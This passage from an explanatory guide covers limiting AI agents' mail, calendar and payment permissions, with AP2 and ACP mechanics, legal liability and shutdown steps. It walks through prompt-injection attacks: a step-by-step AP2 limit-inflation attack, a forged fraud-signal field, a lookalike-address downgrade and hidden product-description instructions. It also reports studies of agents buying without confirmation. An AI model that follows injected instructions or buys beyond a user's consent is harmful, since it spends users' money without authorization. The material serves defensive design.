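The gateway should hold the mail token, because any Gmail token that covers drafts and the trash also allows sending. The agent can then use only the tools the gateway provides. Holding the token makes the gateway a valuable target for attackers, so it should be ordinary code without a language model. On Microsoft 365, the company can leave out the `Mail.Send` permission during the trial period so that the mail service itself blocks sending.

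A company that can't run a gateway should give the agent its own mailbox and let Ana forward selected mail to it. The agent can no longer sort her inbox overnight, but if it follows a hidden instruction, it can access only the messages she has forwarded.

The calendar agent needs less:

| Right | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| See availability | Free/busy times for Ana and her colleagues | It can't reveal details it never receives |
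| Create and move events | Ana's own calendar only | Ben didn't agree to let an agent change his |
| Invite guests | Approved contacts, with standard titles and no description | Invitations are outgoing messages |
| Accept invitations | From known senders, after Ana responds to anyone new | Titles can contain instructions |

Permission to change calendar events usually includes permission to read them, so here too a small program should hold the token and give the agent only the data it needs. For example, the program can notify the agent that an event the agent created has moved, without revealing the titles of other events.

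The company should run the two agents separately, with no shared memory, even though a single agent would be easier to set up. Otherwise, instructions in a stranger's calendar invitation could control the mailbox, as they controlled the windows in the Gemini study. When a supplier's email calls for a meeting, the mail agent can send the calendar agent a form with the guests' addresses, the meeting's length and a range of dates.

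## Payment agents

Ana's mail agent can pass an invoice to a separate payment agent on the same kind of form, which lists only the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date.

Permission to make payments needs tighter limits than permission to handle mail. Making a payment, unlike reading a message, leaves less money for the next one, so some service has to track the total spent. Payments can also be harder to undo. Ana can restore a message from the trash, but a supplier who receives an instant transfer by mistake may keep it. Finally, a purchase can involve a merchant, a bank and a card network, each of which needs evidence that Ana agreed, whereas the mail service alone decides whether her agent may read her mail.

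### Ana's grant in numbers

Suppose that on 1 May Ana lets her agent pay City Electricity and an office supplier, Nordic Office. It may spend up to €500 per payment and €1,200 in total, only in euros and only until 31 May. If S is the amount the agent has already spent under this grant, it can make a payment of x euros only if

x ≤ 500 and S + x ≤ 1,200

and the payee, currency and date also fit. Both amounts matter. Without the total, the agent could make fifty payments of €500, and without the limit per payment, one mistake could use up the whole €1,200.

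Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a standard way to write such limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines them as a list of constraints, which for Ana could look like this:

```json
{
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "m-17", "name": "City Electricity" },
        { "id": "m-42", "name": "Nordic Office" }
      ] },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 50000 },
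    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "ON_DEMAND" },
    { "type": "payment.budget", "currency": "EUR", "max": 1200.00 }
  ],
  "exp": 1780272000
}
```

The recurrence entry lets the agent use the grant more than once, and `exp` is midnight UTC at the end of 31 May. The two amounts use different units. AP2 defines the per-payment limit in cents, so 50000 means €500, but its budget example appears to use whole dollars. Its amount-range example includes 100.50, although the definition requires a whole number of cents. A bank that read 50000 as euros would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit, so the company should test each limit with every provider before relying on it.

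AP2 identifies a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website. That suits online shops, but for transfers Ana's company should also restrict payment to a specific account number. AP2 allows new types of constraint, and a checker that doesn't recognize a constraint must refuse the payment.

The agent also needs to know how much it can still spend. Dakota, a payments company, lets agents look up their spending per payee and in total. The company warns in its documentation that an agent that doesn't check before scheduling a payment may not learn that it is over budget until the due date, when the payment fails.

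### How AP2 works

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact order.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
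|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Permitted merchants and items, and the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider for her | Merchant |
| Open payment | Spending limits, the agent's public key and a link to the open checkout mandate | The user, or the agent's provider for her | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network |
| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed order and its hash | The user or provider if she is present, the agent if she is away | Merchant |
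| Closed payment | Payee, exact amount, card or account, and the hash of the same order | The user or provider if she is present, the agent if she is away | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network |

The credential provider is the company that supplies the card or account details, such as a digital wallet. If Ana is present, a purchase works as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

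1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final order.
2. The agent chooses one of the cards that the credential provider offers.
3. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to an approval screen, which must run without a language model.
4. Ana reads the order and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. The approval screen signs the mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
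6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current order.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

If Ana wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she approves open mandates first. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant checks the permitted merchants and items, while the credential provider checks the spending limits. If the merchant is unsure whether Ana wanted the order, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the order herself.

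Ana's signature on the agent's public key binds the agent to her. A thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. But in one of AP2's two models, the company that provides the agent signs for Ana after she consents on the company's own approval screen. The bank has the company's word that she agreed, which is weaker evidence than her own signature if she and the company later disagree about what she saw.

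Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. According to AP2, two FIDO groups will continue the work, one on agent authentication and one on payments. They can also build on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format that links a user's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. FIDO's involvement could help with consumer agents because many people's phones already hold passkeys, but banks and merchants would still have to accept what the groups produce.

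### A month of purchases

The table follows Ana's agent through May under the grant above.

| Date | Attempted payment | Check | Result | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Monitor, €320 | 320 ≤ 500, and 0 + 320 ≤ 1,200 | Paid | €320 |
| 11 May | Printer, €540 | 540 > 500 | Refused | €320 |
| 15 May | Electricity, €180 | 180 ≤ 500, and 320 + 180 ≤ 1,200 | Paid | €500 |
| 20 May | Desk, approved at €480, now €495 | The order's hash has changed | Refused | €500 |
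| 20 May | The same desk, with a new mandate for €495 | 495 ≤ 500, and 500 + 495 ≤ 1,200 | Paid | €995 |
| 26 May | Chair, €240 | 995 + 240 > 1,200 | Refused | €995 |

On 20 May, Nordic Office added a €15 delivery charge after the agent had signed for €480. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the merchant to compare the hash in the mandate with that of the latest order. The hashes no longer match, so the merchant must refuse the payment, even though €495 is within Ana's limit.

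If Ana is present and approved the desk herself, she has to approve the new price. If she is away, the agent can sign a new mandate for €495 without asking her, because her limits allow it, but it couldn't sign one for €505. A user who sets a generous limit therefore also accepts price increases up to that limit.

The agent could get around the refusal on 11 May if Nordic Office agreed to bill the printer as two orders of €270, because each would be within the per-payment limit. AP2 can also restrict the items, but its item list has to match a whole order, so it works for a single purchase or an identical monthly one but not for a grant covering various office supplies. The company could instead require Ana's approval for a second payment to the same supplier within a day.

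Returning something doesn't free up money under the grant either, because AP2 adds up earlier payments and doesn't subtract refunds. If Ana returns the monitor, the agent still has only €205 left to spend, even though the company will get €320 back. This is inconvenient but safer than counting refunds, which would let a dishonest merchant issue one to make room for another charge.

AP2's budget check also doesn't look up whether Ana is still allowed to make payments. If the company had withdrawn her permission on 15 May, her open mandate would have looked valid for another two weeks. To catch this, the credential provider would need to ask the company, or the company would have to route all payments through its own service. AP2 lets the signer add a status that a checker can look up, but doesn't require one. It recommends the earliest end date that still lets the agent finish its task.

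### Who prevents the agent from paying twice

An agent could overspend by presenting one open mandate to two shops at once, just as two helpers with separate tokens could. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to sign a second purchase on the same mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. The recurrence rule is presumably meant as an exception to this for a grant like Ana's.

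AP2's design assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Yet it allows but doesn't require credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping purchases, which means it relies heavily on the agent to avoid them. Ana's company should keep the agent's signing key in ordinary code that checks each purchase before signing it, and choose a credential provider that keeps its own count of purchases.

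*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (early 2026) examines how to stop attackers from reusing mandates. It combines a check that ties a mandate to its original context with a record that lets the mandate work only once. Each catches failures that the other misses. The record stays small because its size depends on the number of simultaneous payments, not the total number of past payments.

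### Single-use tokens and the card networks' schemes

OpenAI and Stripe took a simpler approach with the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), released in September 2025. When a user buys something through an AI assistant, the assistant's company sends the card details and an allowance to the merchant's payment provider. The provider returns a token, which the assistant passes to the merchant. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits the token to a single use and gives it a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* also ties the token to a currency, a merchant and one checkout session.

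| | AP2 | ACP payment token |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the user agreed | A mandate signed by her or by the agent's provider | The request from the assistant's company |
| Repeated payments | Possible, within a budget | A new token for each payment |
| A higher price after approval | The merchant must refuse because the hash differs | The token's maximum limits the increase |
| Purchases while the user is away | Open mandates set the limits | The assistant's company has to enforce any standing instructions |

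A single-use token leaves little for a thief to steal, and existing payment providers can add it to their systems fairly easily. Checkout.com, for example, offers the token to AI platforms whose requests carry a valid signature, according to its *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page. The signature shows which platform sent the request but not what the user saw, so AP2's mandates are more useful in a dispute over what the user approved.

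The card networks start by establishing which agents to trust. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests so that a merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens that stand in for the user's card number. These schemes can work alongside the others. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (November 2026), a paper on agents that use crypto wallets, describes ACP and Visa's protocol as covering card checkout and agent identity, and AP2 as covering the chain of approvals.

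None of them has become the normal way to shop. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that one large AI assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March and sent buyers to merchants' checkout pages instead. By August, researchers could find no complete public deployment of AP2.

### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, which Google released in April. They rated eight as high risk in at least one configuration and demonstrated all eight on a testbed they built.

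In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. Her shopping agent includes a helper that compares each proposed mandate with her request and warns her of any difference.

1. An update to the helper's instructions lets it accept differences that the context seems to justify.
2. The merchant's catalog claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorization, and that checkout will determine the payee.
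3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee, so the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The helper raises no warning. The user reads the merchant's explanation and approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

According to AP2's documentation, spending limits contain the damage when an agent chooses badly, but this attack changes the limit before the user signs it. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code compare the mandate with the user's stated limit, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum and flag a missing payee. Ana's company could go further and let only Ana or an administrator enter the limits, so the agent never drafts them.

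Another attack exploits a field for fraud signals. In Google's sample code, the shopping agent fills in this field itself, and nobody verifies it. A criminal with a stolen card number can run his own agent, report a low fraud risk and claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra security check. The credential provider and payment processor may then skip the check that would have stopped him.

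Attackers can also turn off AP2's protections. In a third demonstration, a web address with the digit 1 in place of the letter l led the agent to a server that supported only the older version of AP2, which has weaker protection against reuse. Comparing addresses exactly prevents this. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, also forbids either side from completing a purchase without mandates once both have agreed to use them.

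The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against a real bank or card network, which would run its own fraud checks. The severity ratings look fairly consistent. Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original rating.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, as a merchant could, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the user's wishes. In another 10 trials, a malicious user asked for other customers' payment data and got some in two of them.

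The sample is small and the model is old, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence about current agents. The test also ended with a ranking, and the user would still have had to approve the purchase. But a user who asks an agent to compare forty pairs of shoes probably won't repeat the comparison herself, and AP2 doesn't protect her from buying the wrong pair at a fair price.

### When an agent should ask before buying

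An agent can also overstep without any attacker. In an October experiment, *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) compared 16 models with 15 people playing the shopper. Each clothing or hotel case began with a suitable product on good terms, and the researchers then changed one thing at a time, such as making the sale final or removing information about the fit. The people could choose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically", and they most often chose "confirm first".

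The models bought too readily. Some bought even after writing in their answer that the information the shopper cared about was missing. In a follow-up, the researchers changed only the seller, to one with no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, two Gemini 2.5 models bought about a quarter of the time, and the models most prone to buying did so in 93% to 100% of cases.

Shimizu and colleagues told the models that the user didn't want interruptions and that only making a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. These instructions push a model toward buying, though a real shopping product might well use similar ones. The 15 people were also imagining someone else's purchases, and two of them were co-authors, but excluding those two didn't change the main results.

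The participants disagreed with one another about when to buy, but each was fairly consistent. After training on 30 to 40 of one person's decisions, a simple program predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79, better than any combination of model and instructions the researchers tried. What it learned about clothing didn't carry over to hotels. Ana's company already has a fixed rule that sends a payment to her phone if the supplier is new. Extending that rule to cover final sales and unusual prices would take less work than training a program on her decisions.

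Many people would want such a pause. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own.

### Who bears the loss

Many payment protections cover only consumers, so Ana's employer will mostly have to rely on its contracts with its bank and the agent's provider. Suppose Ana also has an agent at home, and it sends $900 to the wrong company.

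In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. If a thief steals Ana's card, she loses at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of discovering the theft. This limit doesn't apply if she gave someone the card or password herself. According to the rule's official commentary, she is then liable for everything that person transfers, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If the same reasoning applies to an agent that has her password, she loses the full $900.

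Regulation E was written with people in mind, and it is unclear how it treats an agent that follows a hidden instruction. The bank could argue that Ana gave the agent access. She could reply that the attacker, to whom she gave no access, really initiated the payment. A payment token with its own limit puts her in a better position than a shared password, because the bank can see the limit and has less excuse for allowing a payment that exceeds it.

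European law puts more of the burden on the bank. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer generally has to confirm an online payment with two different kinds of proof, such as her phone and her fingerprint, which is called strong customer authentication. The resulting code is valid only for the amount and payee she saw, so if the price of a desk rises from €480 to €495, the payment needs a new code. Exemptions exist for some payments of up to €30, for payees on her trusted list and for certain recurring payments. If her bank didn't require strong authentication, she bears the loss from an unauthorized payment only if she acted fraudulently.

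The directive helps less if Ana did authorize the agent and it chose badly, because the payment may then count as authorized. The directive could still let her ask for a refund within eight weeks if the merchant started the payment, she hadn't agreed to an exact amount, and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. A payment under an open mandate of "up to €500" might qualify, although a bank would point out that she had agreed to that maximum.

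Strong authentication also creates problems for the new tokens. The payment processor Worldpay says its version of the ACP token doesn't support 3DS, the card networks' usual way to authenticate an online buyer, or the exemptions from strong authentication. European banks might therefore decline many of these payments.

Card networks have their own dispute rules, which let a cardholder reclaim money if she didn't authorize a payment, or if the goods never arrived or didn't match their description. An agent that buys the wrong shoes within its limits fits none of these well. Under ACP, OpenAI leaves refunds and disputes to the merchant and its payment provider. AP2 supplies signed evidence but leaves the decision to others. The losses would probably fall as follows:

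| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| A provider accepted a payment over the signed limit | The provider that should have refused it |
| The merchant charged more than the approved order | The merchant |
| The agent bought the wrong item within its limits | The user, unless the merchant accepts a return or the agent's provider compensates her |
| An attacker steered an agent that had valid permission | Unclear, and dependent on the country and the type of payment |

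*Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a dispute that a mandate alone can't settle. A user asks an agent to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The agent reads the whole rate page and still can't tell whether the final price will fit the budget. If it books anyway and the charge is too high, the outcome of the dispute may depend on what the page showed. Agents should therefore keep a copy of the offer along with the receipt, and stop if they can't find the full price.

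### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Even if Ana, her bank and her employer all agree to a purchase, the shop may not want to deal with an agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as ordinary browsing and of continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer and should be able to do what she can.

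In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from entering Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to prove that Comet had done so with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order was preliminary and didn't decide the case, and an appeals court then temporarily put it on hold.

The judge's reasoning has a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. The same appeals court held that the members' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. The court compared the company to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box, but who still needs the bank's permission to enter the building.

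Perplexity's position has some merit, because a shop that can exclude agents can also exclude price comparisons that help its customers. But the comparison with a customer's own rights is incomplete, because the rule that E(t) stays within U(t) limits what an agent may do without obliging a website to accept the agent. If the shop's terms forbid agents, Ana's company should have its agent prepare the order for Ana to place, or use a shop that openly accepts agents.

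### Closing payment authority

When Erik retires Ana's agent, he can follow the general shutdown order, but payments leave behind more than access tokens.

| What remains | Why it can outlast the agent | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | They remain valid until their end date | Destroy the agent's private key and ask the credential provider to refuse them |
| Unused payment tokens | The provider has already issued them | Ask the provider to invalidate them, or wait for them to expire |
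| Cards saved at shops | The shop keeps its own copy or token | Delete the card from each shop account |
| Subscriptions | The merchant starts each charge | Cancel with the merchant, then block further charges at the bank |
| Permissions in a crypto wallet | Another program may still be able to take funds | Revoke them from the wallet |
| Pending refunds | The money hasn't arrived yet | Keep the receiving account open and send notices to a person |

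Destroying the private key is an effective way to close AP2's open mandates, because nobody can use them to make a purchase without the key. If an attacker may have copied the key, Erik has to rely on the credential provider instead. He can find outstanding mandates more easily if the agent program lists them, which AP2 recommends but doesn't require.

A user should cancel subscriptions before closing the card they are charged to. Card networks often send merchants the new number when a bank reissues a card, so replacing the card may not stop the charges. If a subscription is paid directly from a US consumer's bank account, Regulation E lets the consumer stop a scheduled payment by telling the bank at least three business days beforehand. Stopping the payment doesn't end the contract, and the merchant may still claim that the consumer owes the money.

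Refunds usually go back to the card or account used for the purchase. If the agent used a virtual card, Erik should block new purchases on it but let it accept refunds until the €320 for the returned monitor arrives. He also needs to redirect the merchant's messages, since a request for a return label would otherwise go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

The company's payment records should include the mandates, receipts and saved offers. AP2 doesn't set a retention period, but card disputes can arrive months after a purchase, and European customers generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment.
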